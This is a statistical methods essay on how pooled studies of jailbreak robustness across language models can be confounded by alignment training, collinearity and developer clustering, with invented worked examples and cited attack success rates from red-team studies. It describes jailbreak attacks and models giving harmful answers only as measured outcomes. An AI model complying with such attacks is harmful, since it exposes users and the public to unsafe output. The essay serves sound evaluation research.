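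If alignment training and capability both increase refusal, controlling for refusal can create a false association between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. Suppose that refusal R is A + C, where A is alignment training and C is capability, and that resistance is 0.5A regardless of capability. A weak model with C = 1 and A = 3 refuses as often as a strong one with C = 3 and A = 1, since R is 4 for both, but the weak model has a resistance of 1.5 and the strong one 0.5. Among models that refuse equally often, the more capable ones have had less alignment training, so they are easier to jailbreak. Substituting A = R − C gives a resistance of 0.5R − 0.5C, so the regression assigns capability a slope of −0.5.

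Random noise in an indicator would instead leave capability looking protective in this setting. The two errors can partly cancel, so a slope near zero does not prove that the control worked. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, a paper about people's judgements of their own performance, warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the effect "may just as easily introduce bias instead of removing it".

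The refusal rate also partly measures the outcome. A plain request is an attack of zero strength, and a model that answers it will often answer the jailbroken version too. If both rates come from the same requests and the same judge, they also share errors. The refusal rate then explains much of the variation in attack success without giving any information about how the developer trained the model.

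Some benchmarks control for a model's unsafe-answer rate without an attack in the score itself. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports a "Resilience Gap", the rate of unsafe answers under attack minus the rate without an attack. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. Subtracting the baseline has the same effect as including it in the regression with a slope fixed at 1. A model whose unsafe rate rises from 40% to 45% then looks more resilient than one whose rate rises from 2% to 12%, even though attacks on it would succeed far more often.

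Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Perhaps the attacks made the harmful intent more obvious or confused the models. The gap is a reasonable way to study what an attack adds, but it does not show how safe a model is under attack. An analyst who uses the refusal rate as a control should measure it on different requests from those in the attack, and publish the capability slope with and without this control.

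### How strong must a hidden confounder be?

An analyst without a good indicator can instead ask how strongly the missing variable would have to affect the results to overturn them. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) measures a confounder's strength by the share of the variation in the supposed cause that it explains, and the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains once the supposed cause is in the regression. If the regression has other controls, both shares refer to the variation that those controls leave unexplained.

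Their robustness value (RV) is the size both shares must reach, if they are equal, to reduce the estimated effect to zero:

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

Here t is the t-value of the slope, and df is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. Both appear in ordinary regression output.

Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate the robustness value (RV) with a survey of people in Darfur, Sudan, which found that those physically harmed in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes towards peace. The slope had a t-value of 4.18 with 783 degrees of freedom, so f = 4.18 / 27.98 = 0.149 and RV = 13.9%. A hidden confounder that explained less than 13.9% of the residual variance in both harm and attitudes could not reduce the slope to zero.

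The table applies the formula to three results from earlier sections. It treats each as a straight-line fit with one predictor, so f² is R² / (1 − R²). It also treats the language models as independent, which makes all three results look more robust than they are. The fifth column uses Cinelli and Hazlett's version of the formula for losing significance at the 5% level. The last column gives the share of the remaining outcome variation that alignment training would have to explain to remove the trend, assuming it has a correlation of 0.8 with the predictor.

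| Result | Models | R² | Robustness value | To lose significance | Outcome share needed if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues: capable models resist jailbreaks better | 25 | 0.83 | 85% | 80% | impossible |
| Schreiber and Goldstein: larger models lose more from insecure code | 13 | 0.45 | 58% | 18% | 46% |
| Ren and colleagues: capable chat models resist jailbreaks less (strongest correlation) | 26 | 0.18 | 37% | 4% | 13% |

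The robustness value alone can be too reassuring, because it assumes that the confounder is as strongly associated with capability as with attack success. Alignment training is probably more closely linked to capability than most hidden variables are to the cause under study. The robustness value for Ren and colleagues' trend is 37%, but a confounder that has a correlation of 0.8 with capability needs to explain only 13% of the remaining variation in attack success.

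Leaving alignment training out of the regression would make capable models look safer, as it did in the invented table of six models. This bias could not produce Ren and colleagues' trend, which runs the other way, and would more likely hide part of it. Explaining that trend away would require a different confounder. Alignment training could explain Schreiber and Goldstein's trend only if it makes models easier to corrupt, as West and Aydin fear.

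Alignment training could still explain Panfilov and colleagues' trend, but only if it correlates strongly with capability. Even if it accounted for all the remaining variation in attack success, the correlation would have to be at least 0.91, because the R² for capability is 0.83. That R² leaves out the four early Llama models, whose alignment training most clearly did not match their capability. A correlation that high is easier to believe among the other 25 models, and Panfilov and colleagues assume that alignment training and capability rise together when they use MMLU-Pro to stand for safety tuning.

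Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest comparing the hidden confounder with a measured variable. In the Darfur study, attackers targeted women in particular, so gender was a natural comparison. A confounder as strongly related to harm and attitudes as gender would explain 1% of the harm and 12% of the attitudes, not enough to remove the result. In a pooled study, release date is an obvious choice, but it may be too strong to be useful. If date explains half the variation in capability, a hidden confounder as strong as date would explain the other half, leaving no variation from which to estimate capability's effect.

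### Giving every model the same alignment training

Researchers can avoid the missing variable by giving base models the same alignment training themselves. Panfilov and colleagues rejected this for their target models as too expensive and unrepresentative of the models people use. It is still the better design for measuring the effect of capability when alignment training stays fixed.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, held safety training constant on a small scale for a different purpose. They started with one-billion-parameter base models built from 25 pretraining data recipes, with three training runs per recipe. They then gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. A perfect indicator of safety training would have had the same value for all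 of them.

The models still differed in how often jailbreaks got past their refusals. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the average rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data recipe). The shares also describe only the variation among models trained alike, which may be small compared with the gaps between developers.

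Variation from training runs and the order of examples is mostly luck, so it adds scatter to a pooled regression but should not bias the capability slope. The data recipe is a more serious problem because better pretraining data can also raise a model's capability score. Even if every developer published its full safety training, an analyst would still need to know what went into the pretraining data, which developers also disclose little about.

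## Can a regression separate two causes that rise together?

If developers give their most capable models the most alignment training, few models will be high in capability and low in alignment training, or the reverse. This strong correlation between predictors, called collinearity, makes their separate slopes uncertain, even with a perfect indicator of alignment training. The regression as a whole can still predict attack success well.

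### Why capability and alignment training go together

One reason is money, since a developer that can afford a long pretraining run can usually also afford safety researchers. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from thirteen families on five sets of harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were far safer than the worst families. Li and colleagues suggest that such gaps may reflect how much each developer invests in safety research and how mature its training process is, but they had no spending figures to check this.

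Time has a similar effect, because newer models tend to be more capable and to get more safety work. Li and colleagues conclude that the Qwen, GLM and Mistral developers all put more emphasis on safety in 2025 while also improving capability. They report a 40.2% reduction in attack success rate between a Mistral model from September 2023 and one from December 2025.

Alignment training may also raise capability scores directly. People prefer correct answers, so training a model on their preferences may teach it to be right more often. Ren and colleagues list this among the intuitive arguments they think need testing. Their data are mixed. TruthfulQA scores rise more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models (a slope of 38.2 against 30.8), but some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. They did not score the same models before and after preference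 training, which would be a proper test.

Companies disclose too little about alignment training for anyone to calculate its correlation with capability across developers. Ren and colleagues did measure the rank correlation between capability and training compute, which was 96.5% among base models. This figure doesn't involve alignment training, but it shows how closely two quantities can rise together when both grow with a developer's budget. If spending on alignment training grew in step with compute, its correlation with capability could be about as high.

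The correlation between capability and alignment training could also be much lower. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined AI agents are to take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Perhaps alignment training follows capability only loosely, which would make their effects easier for a regression to separate. Or perhaps it follows closely, which would make them harder to separate, and capability itself worsens behaviour enough to cancel the benefit of the training. The correlation of 0.10 is compatible with both explanations.

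### Variance inflation

Put capability C and alignment training A on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. A regression on both estimates the slope for capability from the part of C that A does not predict. The best straight-line prediction of C from A is rA, so this part is C − rA. Its variance is

1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r²

The variance of an estimated slope is inversely proportional to the variance of the predictor behind it. Compared with uncorrelated predictors, the variance of the capability slope is therefore larger by a factor of

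VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

The slopes for capability and alignment training have the same variance inflation factor (VIF). With more than two predictors, r² becomes the share of one predictor's variance that all the others explain together. Adding release date or family labels can therefore raise the VIF for capability but cannot lower it.

The standard error of a slope also depends on the number of models n and on R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors explain together. With two standardised predictors it is

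SE = √[(1 − R²) / ((n − 3)(1 − r²))]

With 26 models, as in Ren and colleagues' chat sample, and with r = 0.9 and R² = 0.3, the standard error is √(0.7 / (23 × 0.19)) = 0.40. If one standard deviation more capability truly changes the outcome by 0.3 standard deviations, the study has only about an 11% chance of finding the effect significant at the 5% level.

Analysts usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for the 5% significance level plus 0.84 for 80% power). With a true effect of 0.3, the standard error would have to fall to 0.3 / 2.8 = 0.107, which takes roughly 320 independent models. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, keeping both R² and the true effect at 0.3.

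| Correlation r | VIF | Standard error with 26 models | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.20 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.29 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.40 | 320 |
| 0.965 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 890 |

Pooled attack studies have a few dozen models at most, so even without collinearity they would struggle to detect an effect of this size. Wang and colleagues calculated that with about 19 models, after adjusting for capability, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more in their agent benchmarks.

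The common rule of thumb that a VIF above 10 signals severe collinearity, repeated in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026), is a poor guide. At r = 0.9 the VIF is only 5.3, yet the study in the example would miss the effect about nine times out of ten. Conversely, *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) argues that a VIF of 10, 20 or even 40 does not by itself discredit a result, because the sample may be large or the outcome may contain little noise. Panfilov and colleagues' fit had 25 models and an R² of 0.83. If an alignment indicator with r = 0.9 were added to that regression, the standard error would be about 0.20, half as large as in the example.

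### An uncertain split

Collinearity does not bias the estimated slopes if the regression includes every relevant variable in the right form and the predictors are measured accurately. The slopes will be right on average over many samples, but in any one sample both can be far off. If r is the correlation between capability and alignment, the errors in their slopes have a correlation of −r, so when the capability slope is too high, the alignment slope is usually too low by a similar amount.

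The regression therefore estimates the sum of the slopes much more precisely than either slope alone. In the example with 26 models and r = 0.9, the sum has a standard error of 0.18 and the difference has a standard error of 0.78. The sum describes what happens when a developer raises capability and alignment training together, as developers usually do. So a pooled regression can forecast the next typical model quite well but give almost no information about which cause is responsible.

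Collinearity can worsen the bias from a misspecified regression. When the regression omits a cause of attack success, the bias in the capability slope depends on the covariance between that cause and C − rA, divided by 1 − r². At r = 0.9, this division multiplies a small covariance by more than five. An imperfect alignment indicator biases the slope in a similar way. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that no VIF threshold can rule out false positives among correlated predictors, so a low VIF does not make a significant slope more believable.

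Here are eight invented models, with capability and alignment training each scored from 1 to 8. The alignment column is accurate, and the correlation between the two predictors is 0.96.

| Model | Capability | Alignment training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| F | 2 | 3 | 39% |
| G | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| H | 4 | 4 | 55% |
| J | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| K | 6 | 5 | 45% |
| L | 7 | 8 | 46% |
| M | 8 | 8 | 35% |

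To keep the arithmetic simple, the regression uses the attack success rate (ASR) instead of its logit. With all eight models, each point of capability raises the ASR by 1.9 percentage points and each point of alignment training lowers it by 5.0, so alignment training seems to protect models while capability seems to make them slightly easier to attack. Without model F, each point of capability lowers the ASR by 7.0 points and each point of alignment training raises it by 2.2. Removing that one row flips both signs but changes the sum of the slopes much less, from −3.1 to −4.8.

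With all eight models, the standard errors are 4.7 for capability and 4.5 for alignment training, large enough to show that the split between the two is unreliable. Without F, the remaining models lie close to a plane, the standard errors shrink, and the capability slope becomes highly significant (t = −5.6). A reader who saw only the second regression would conclude with some confidence that capability protects models.

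Real results can be nearly as unstable, even without a second predictor. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they removed one developer at a time from the 18, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They also measured the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks. It was negative for the first 21 models, +0.54 for the next six, and +0.01 for the thirteen after that. Small samples are enough to explain these swings, and estimates from a regression that also divides a shared trend between two predictors will vary more.

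### What the remedies assume

Several textbook remedies for collinearity produce steadier estimates, but each does so by adding an assumption about how to divide the shared trend. The table shows the results of applying them to the same eight models.

| Method | Capability slope | Alignment slope | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression | +1.9 | −5.0 | None |
| Drop alignment training | −3.1 | 0 | Alignment training has no effect of its own |
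| Drop capability | 0 | −3.3 | Capability has no effect of its own |
| Ridge penalty | −0.5 | −2.6 | Both effects are small and of similar size |
| First principal component | −1.7 | −1.6 | Both standardised effects are equal |
| Residualise alignment training on capability | −3.1 | −5.0 | The shared trend belongs to capability |
| Residualise capability on alignment training | +1.9 | −3.3 | The shared trend belongs to alignment training |

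If an analyst drops one of the two predictors, the regression attributes the whole trend to the other. The slope is −3.1 for capability alone and −3.3 for alignment training alone, so whichever predictor the analyst keeps appears to protect models. A pooled study without an alignment column attributes the whole trend to capability by default.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared slopes to the usual sum of squared errors, which shrinks the slopes. For two standardised predictors with correlation r, a penalty of strength k multiplies the sum of the slopes by (1 + r) / (1 + r + k) and their difference by (1 − r) / (1 − r + k). With k = 0.1, as in the table, the sum keeps 95% of its value and the difference only 31%. The penalty therefore hardly changes the well-estimated total but pushes the two slopes towards equality. This may be useful to an analyst with good reason to expect similar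 effects, but otherwise much of the estimated split comes from the penalty.

Salmerón Gómez (2021), in *The Raise Regression*, notes that penalised methods such as ridge reduce variance but add bias, and that they seem to lose the usual significance tests. The paper formalises an alternative that keeps the tests and the fit. This method stretches the part of one predictor that the other does not predict, which lowers the correlation between them. In the eight-model example, stretching alignment training moves the capability slope from +1.9 towards −3.1, its value when alignment training is left out of the regression. The analyst still has to choose which predictor to stretch and how far.

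Another remedy replaces the two predictors with their first principal component. For two standardised predictors with a positive correlation, this is always their equally weighted sum, regardless of the outcome. At r = 0.9 it captures 95% of their variance. The other 5% is the difference between capability and alignment training, the only part of the data that could separate their effects. Discarding it makes the regression stable but leaves it unable to estimate the two effects separately. This was not a problem for Ren and colleagues, who only wanted a single capability score.

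Residualising alignment training on capability means predicting each model's alignment training from its capability and keeping only the part that capability doesn't predict. That remainder is uncorrelated with capability, so the VIF falls to 1 and the standard error of the capability slope falls from 4.7 to 1.4. The alignment slope and its standard error don't change. But the capability slope now includes the effect of the alignment training that usually comes with capability. This is defensible if capability leads to alignment training, for example because developers align a model more heavily when they see that it is powerful. If a large budget produces both, there is no good reason to attribute that effect to capability.

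Vanhove (2021), in *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, argues that common remedies for collinearity only sidestep the perceived problem, by biasing the estimates or reformulating the model. O'Brien warns that these remedies can create worse problems than the ones they solve. It is more honest for a pooled study to report the full regression with its wide intervals, together with the sum of the slopes.

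### Models off the trend

More models help only if they depart from the usual pattern. In the eight-model example, the usual pattern is that alignment training equals capability. F and L have one point more alignment training than that, and G and K have one point less. The slope for alignment training works out as

(39 − 60 − 45 + 46) / 4 = −5.0

The alignment slope depends only on the ASRs of F, G, K and L. E, H, J and M lie exactly on the trend, so they don't affect the slope. Adding a thousand more models like them would improve the estimates of the overall trend and the noise, but it would not change the −5.0 or improve the estimate of the split between the two causes.

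A model's contribution to separating the two causes grows with the square of its distance from the trend. At r = 0.9, the 320 models from the power calculation carry about as much information for this as 16 models whose alignment training is two standard deviations above or below the trend, assuming the relationship is still linear that far out. A pooled study would therefore gain far more from each well-chosen exception than from each additional ordinary model.

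Some real models are plausible exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B seems to be a relatively weak model with heavy alignment training, since it was the safest of the 32 open models Li and colleagues tested, some of which have more than ten times as many parameters. Seed-OSS-36B and GLM-4.5-Air look like the reverse, because both were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from a year earlier. *PropensityBench* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models with the strongest harmful tendencies and that Claude 4 Sonnet had much weaker ones, although both have high ability ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 had high capability but only moderate safety scores.

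Pairs of models with matched capability scores are easier to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B score almost the same on the science questions of GPQA (33.3 and 33.2). Their safety scores on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, are 0.81 and 0.24. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so weak models can look well aligned. Llama-3.1-8B has the best safety score of the 18 models in that comparison, at 0.89, and one of the lowest GPQA scores. Because Haiku and Mixtral score about the same on GPQA, incompetence is a less likely explanation for the gap between their safety scores.

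In all of these examples, as with refusal rates, the evidence for light or heavy alignment training is the models' own behaviour. It would be circular to label Gemini 2.5 Pro "lightly aligned" because it misbehaves and then use that label to explain the misbehaviour.

Comparing pairs of models with a known difference in training avoids this problem. DeepSeek further trained existing models, including Llama-3.1-70B, on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues found the new models consistently less safe than the originals. For the Llama model, the attack success rate on one set of requests rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The extra training was meant to improve reasoning, so these models probably gained capability while losing safety, against the usual trend. They also found large safety gaps between the instruct and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next, which share a base model and differ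 only in later training.

Comparing model sizes within a family, as Bowen and colleagues did, is another way to vary capability separately, provided the developer gave every size similar alignment training. Li and colleagues found that larger models were less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, but safer in Gemma. They caution that safety training is not directly comparable across the models in their study.

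Researchers can also create exceptions. Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 models, which left capable models with very little working alignment training. A pooled study could include the original and altered copies of each model as separate rows, which would sharply lower the correlation between the two predictors. The regression would then depend on the assumption that removing alignment training has the opposite effect of adding it. The extra fine-tuning may also damage a model in other ways, as the loss of instruction-following in the larger Qwen2.5 models suggests.

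## How many independent models does a pooled study contain?

The power calculations above counted every model as a separate piece of evidence, but models from one developer usually share training data, safety examples and a policy on what to refuse. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models from only eight developers. Alibaba made eight of them (all Qwen1.5); Meta made five; Mistral and the makers of Falcon made three each; Google, DeepSeek and the makers of Yi made two each; and Databricks made one. If Alibaba's training happens to make its models resist a certain jailbreak, all eight Qwen1.5 models will lie on the same side of the regression line, and an analyst may mistake that single effect for eight independent pieces of evidence about capability.

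Panfilov and colleagues tested targets from even fewer developers. Ten of their 29 targets are Llama models, seven are Qwen2.5 models, and the other twelve come from five more developers. They ran many attackers against these targets, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The extra pairs make each target's curve more precise, but they don't add targets.

### What shared errors cost

Take m models from one developer. Suppose that each model's error has variance σ² and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is mσ² from the individual models plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

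σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the errors of a developer's m models have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is (σ²/m)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], compared with σ²/m for independent errors. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent models that would give the same precision. Ren and colleagues' sample has 26 / 8 = 3.25 models per developer on average. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2.25 × 0.6 = 2.35, and the 26 models carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they carry as much as eight, one for each developer.

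Unequal group sizes shrink the effective sample further, because large groups contain many pairs of models, and the eight Qwen1.5 models alone form 28. The relevant group size is the average taken over models, 4.6, which gives an effective sample of about 8.

The value of 0.6 is an assumption. In Chang and colleagues' small models, the pretraining data recipe explained about half the variance in jailbreak success, so two models that shared only the recipe would have a correlation of about 0.5. Real models from one developer share more than a data recipe, but they also differ in size.

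These numbers apply to averages. They also apply to the slope of any variable that is the same for all of a developer's models, such as a label for the company's safety policy. Capability varies a lot within a developer, and comparing the smallest Qwen1.5 model with the largest cancels whatever error they share. For a slope, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρ

where ρₓ is the correlation in capability between two models from the same developer. The published capability scores give ρₓ = 0.15. With m = 4.6 and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is only 1.32, and the effective sample is about 20.

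| Error correlation ρ | Effective models for an average, equal groups | Effective models for an average, actual groups | Effective models for the capability slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 17 |

Clustering therefore hurts the alignment-training slope more than the capability slope. If the alignment-training indicator hardly varies within a developer, its slope rests on about eight observations, while the capability slope may rest on twenty. But the last column assumes that capability has the same effect in every developer's models. This is doubtful, because Bowen and colleagues found that the trend in Gemma 2 was the opposite of that in the other series, and Li and colleagues also found Gemma to be an exception.

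Sorting models by developer can also treat a model as unrelated to the one it was built from. Academic researchers made the two Vicuna models in Panfilov and colleagues' sample by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2, and DeepSeek has released models built on Llama 3.1.

### Wider intervals

The table gives 95% intervals for Ren and colleagues' three jailbreak correlations among chat models, under three assumptions about the effective sample size. Negative values mean that more capable models were easier to attack.

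| Attack | Correlation | 26 models | 20 models | 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompts | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.08 | −0.66 to 0.15 | −0.77 to 0.35 |
| Prompts written by a language model | −0.43 | −0.70 to −0.05 | −0.73 to 0.02 | −0.82 to 0.23 |
| Automatically optimised suffixes | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.12 | −0.65 to 0.18 | −0.76 to 0.38 |

If all 26 models count as independent, only the correlation for prompts written by a language model is distinguishable from zero. Even the mild correction to 20 independent models makes it indistinguishable from zero. The agreement between the three attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three ran on the same 26 models. If the Qwen1.5 models are unusual, they affect every row.

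The base-model correlations are more robust. The weakest of the three is −0.62, and its interval with 11 effective models is still entirely negative, from −0.89 to −0.02. So Ren and colleagues' data support a trend among base models even after a severe correction, but they leave the direction among chat models uncertain.

### Falling within families, rising between them

Clustering can also make the slope itself misleading. Here are nine invented models from three families.

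| Family | Capability scores | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| U | 20, 30, 40 | 30%, 25%, 20% |
| V | 40, 50, 60 | 50%, 45%, 40% |
| W | 60, 70, 80 | 70%, 65%, 60% |

Within each family, the ASR falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of capability. Between families, it rises by 10 percentage points for every 10 points of average capability. A regression that ignores the families gives a slope of +0.7, so more capable models look easier to attack. This could happen if W's developer had the largest pretraining budget and the least interest in safety, while all three developers protected their larger models better than their smaller ones.

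A regression with family fixed effects gives each family its own constant, as Bowen and colleagues did for each model series:

ASR = a(family) + b × capability + error

Here b is −0.5, the slope inside each family. Another version keeps both slopes:

ASR = a + b(within) × (capability − family average) + b(between) × family average + error

The pooled slope is an average of the within-family and between-family slopes, weighted by the shares of the variation in capability that lie within and between families. In the example, 20% lies within families and 80% between them, so the pooled slope is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.7. In Ren and colleagues' chat sample, about 63% of the variation lies within developers, so a straight-line fit to their data would give more weight to the within-developer slope.

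That slope would come largely from one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen1.5 models range from half a billion to 110 billion parameters and supply 54% of the within-developer variation in capability. Meta supplies 17%, Falcon 14%, and Databricks none, because it has only one model in the pool. If the true slope differs from developer to developer, an average with these weights is about as uncertain as an equally weighted average over three developers, and adding more Alibaba models wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

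Including a separate constant for each developer removes the effect of the alignment training its models share, and of any house style that a judge might score too leniently. It doesn't remove differences in size, version and alignment training between the developer's models. For example, Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes at the same time. Panfilov and colleagues' fitted lines give an ASR of 34% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 58% for the 70-billion one, against an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.62, about the strongest in their study. They suspect that adversarial training protected the smaller model. If the larger one didn't get the same training, or benefited less from it, a fixed-effects regression would wrongly attribute the resulting difference in ASR to capability.

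Versions from one developer can differ just as much. In 2026, red-teamers ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests for each. A panel of five language models judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if at least four agreed. The attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, the oldest of the three, 2.72% for Fable 5, and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. A regression with one constant per developer would give all three models the same constant, although the odds of a successful attack were about three times as high for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5.

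Part of that gap comes from how often the models answered at all. Opus 4.8 gave some answer to 91% of the attacks, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attacks that got an answer, those that repeatedly revised their prompts succeeded at similar rates across the three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. Success rates for one-shot persuasion still differed, at 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. The ranking also depends on the judging rule. Opus 4.8 was the least robust when agreement from one or two judges was enough to count an attack as successful.

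The red-teamers used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have inflated its figure. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but robustness clearly doesn't carry over from one release to the next at the same company.

In a pooled study, models from the same developer add little independent evidence if they are very alike. If they differ a lot, they add more, but a developer label is then a poor control for alignment training.

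### Clustered standard errors

A common remedy keeps the pooled slope but replaces its ordinary standard error with a clustered one. Ordinary standard errors treat each model's error as unrelated to the others, while clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a family. To compute the clustered standard error, the analyst multiplies each model's residual by its capability score minus the overall average, adds these products within each family, squares the family totals and adds the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the sum of squared differences between each model's capability score and the average gives the standard error.

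In the invented example, the family totals are 120, −240 and 120. Their squares add up to 86,400, and the variation in capability is 3,000, so the clustered standard error is √86,400 / 3,000 = 0.10, compared with an ordinary standard error of 0.23. Clustering makes the slope of +0.7 look more than twice as precise, even though the slope has the wrong sign for every family. The usual small-sample correction raises the clustered standard error only to 0.13.

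The method estimates how much family totals vary, and three families are far too few for that. The line was also fitted to those three families, which makes the totals smaller than totals of the true errors would be. As a rule of thumb, the method needs at least 30 or so clusters, and more if they are very unequal in size. Ren and colleagues' models come from eight developers, one of which supplies nearly a third of them.

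An analyst with eight developers as clusters can compare the t-value with the t distribution for seven degrees of freedom, which raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to 2.36. A safer method is the wild cluster bootstrap. It assumes that capability has no effect, flips the signs of all of a developer's residuals together, and refits the regression for each combination of flips. The p-value is the share of refits that produce a t-value at least as large in magnitude as the observed one. Eight developers allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and half of them mirror the other half, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. Neither correction changes the estimated slope, so the analyst still needs fixed effects or the within-between split to detect a reversal.

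### The four early Llama targets

Panfilov and colleagues' headline fit shows how one model family can affect a pooled result. Their R² of 0.83 excludes four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table compares each excluded model with a target that has almost the same MMLU-Pro score. The attack success rates come from the published lines for the attacker that scores 0.62.

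| Excluded target | Score | ASR | Similar target | Score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.21 | 12% | Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 93% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.26 | 10% | Vicuna-13B | 0.27 | 89% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 14% | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.33 | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 34% | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 69% |

The Vicuna rows are the most informative because Vicuna started from the same pretrained weights as Llama 2 and was then trained differently, so pretraining data and architecture can't explain the gap of about 80 points between them. When attacker and target are equally capable, the two 13-billion-parameter models differ by 3.5 in the logit of the ASR, and the 7-billion ones by 4.3. On Panfilov and colleagues' median curve, the logit differs by about 3.8 between their least and most capable open targets. Safety tuning as strong as Llama 2's may therefore matter as much as the full range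 of capability scores among those targets, although the curve's slope comes mostly from comparing different attackers.

A rough calculation shows how much excluding the four Llama models improves the fit. If the other 25 targets have an average ASR of 80% with a standard deviation of 25 points, their total squared variation is 25 × 25² = 15,625. The curve leaves 17% of this, about 2,700, unexplained. If the curve predicts about 90% for the four Llama models, it misses them by 78, 80, 76 and 56 points, which adds about 21,400 to the unexplained variation. Including the four also raises the total variation to about 29,400, so R² falls from 0.83 to 1 − 24,100 / 29,400, or about 0.2. A curve refitted to all 29 targets would do somewhat better.

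Panfilov and colleagues disclose the exclusion and attribute the four models' robustness to their safety training. They also note that later Llama models return to the trend, which is a fair reason to leave the four out of a forecast for a typical new model. But it is a poor reason to leave them out when testing whether capability itself protects models, because answering that requires models that are off the trend. Dropping them makes capability look like a better explanation than it is.

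The choice also splits the Llama 3 family, since the 70-billion-parameter model stays in. Panfilov and colleagues leave the same four models out of their forecast, citing poor fit. The Llama 2 models do fit poorly, as their individual lines explain only 9% to 39% of the variance in ASR. But the line for Llama 3 8B explains 56%, more than the lines for o3 (29%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (31%), which they kept.

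### Leaving out one family at a time

A better rule is to leave out each family in turn, refit the regression, and publish all the slopes, so that no one has to decide which models are outliers. The table shows the results for the 22 open-weight targets, using the same fitted ASRs as above. A positive rank correlation means that more capable targets are easier to attack.

| Left out | Targets remaining | Rank correlation of capability and ASR |
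|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 0.09 |
| All ten Llama models | 12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15 | 0.17 |
| Mistral | 19 | 0.10 |
| Vicuna | 20 | 0.12 |
| Only the four early Llama models | 18 | −0.18 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The one with the published exclusion is the most negative, but still weak. The ASRs are fitted values, many near 100%, so the exact ranks are noisy. Even so, the open models alone show no clear decline. The steep part of the published curve must come mainly from the seven closed targets, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies may also have trained their models more heavily against attacks, or screened requests before the model saw them. The sample has no open model of similar capability for comparison.

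A leave-one-out check can't find every problem. In the invented example, the slope is +0.4 without U or without W and +0.79 without V, so the result looks stable even though the slope within every family is negative. An analyst should therefore also report the within-family slope. That slope can also look solid until the analyst removes the one family that supplies most of it, as Qwen1.5 might in Ren and colleagues' data.

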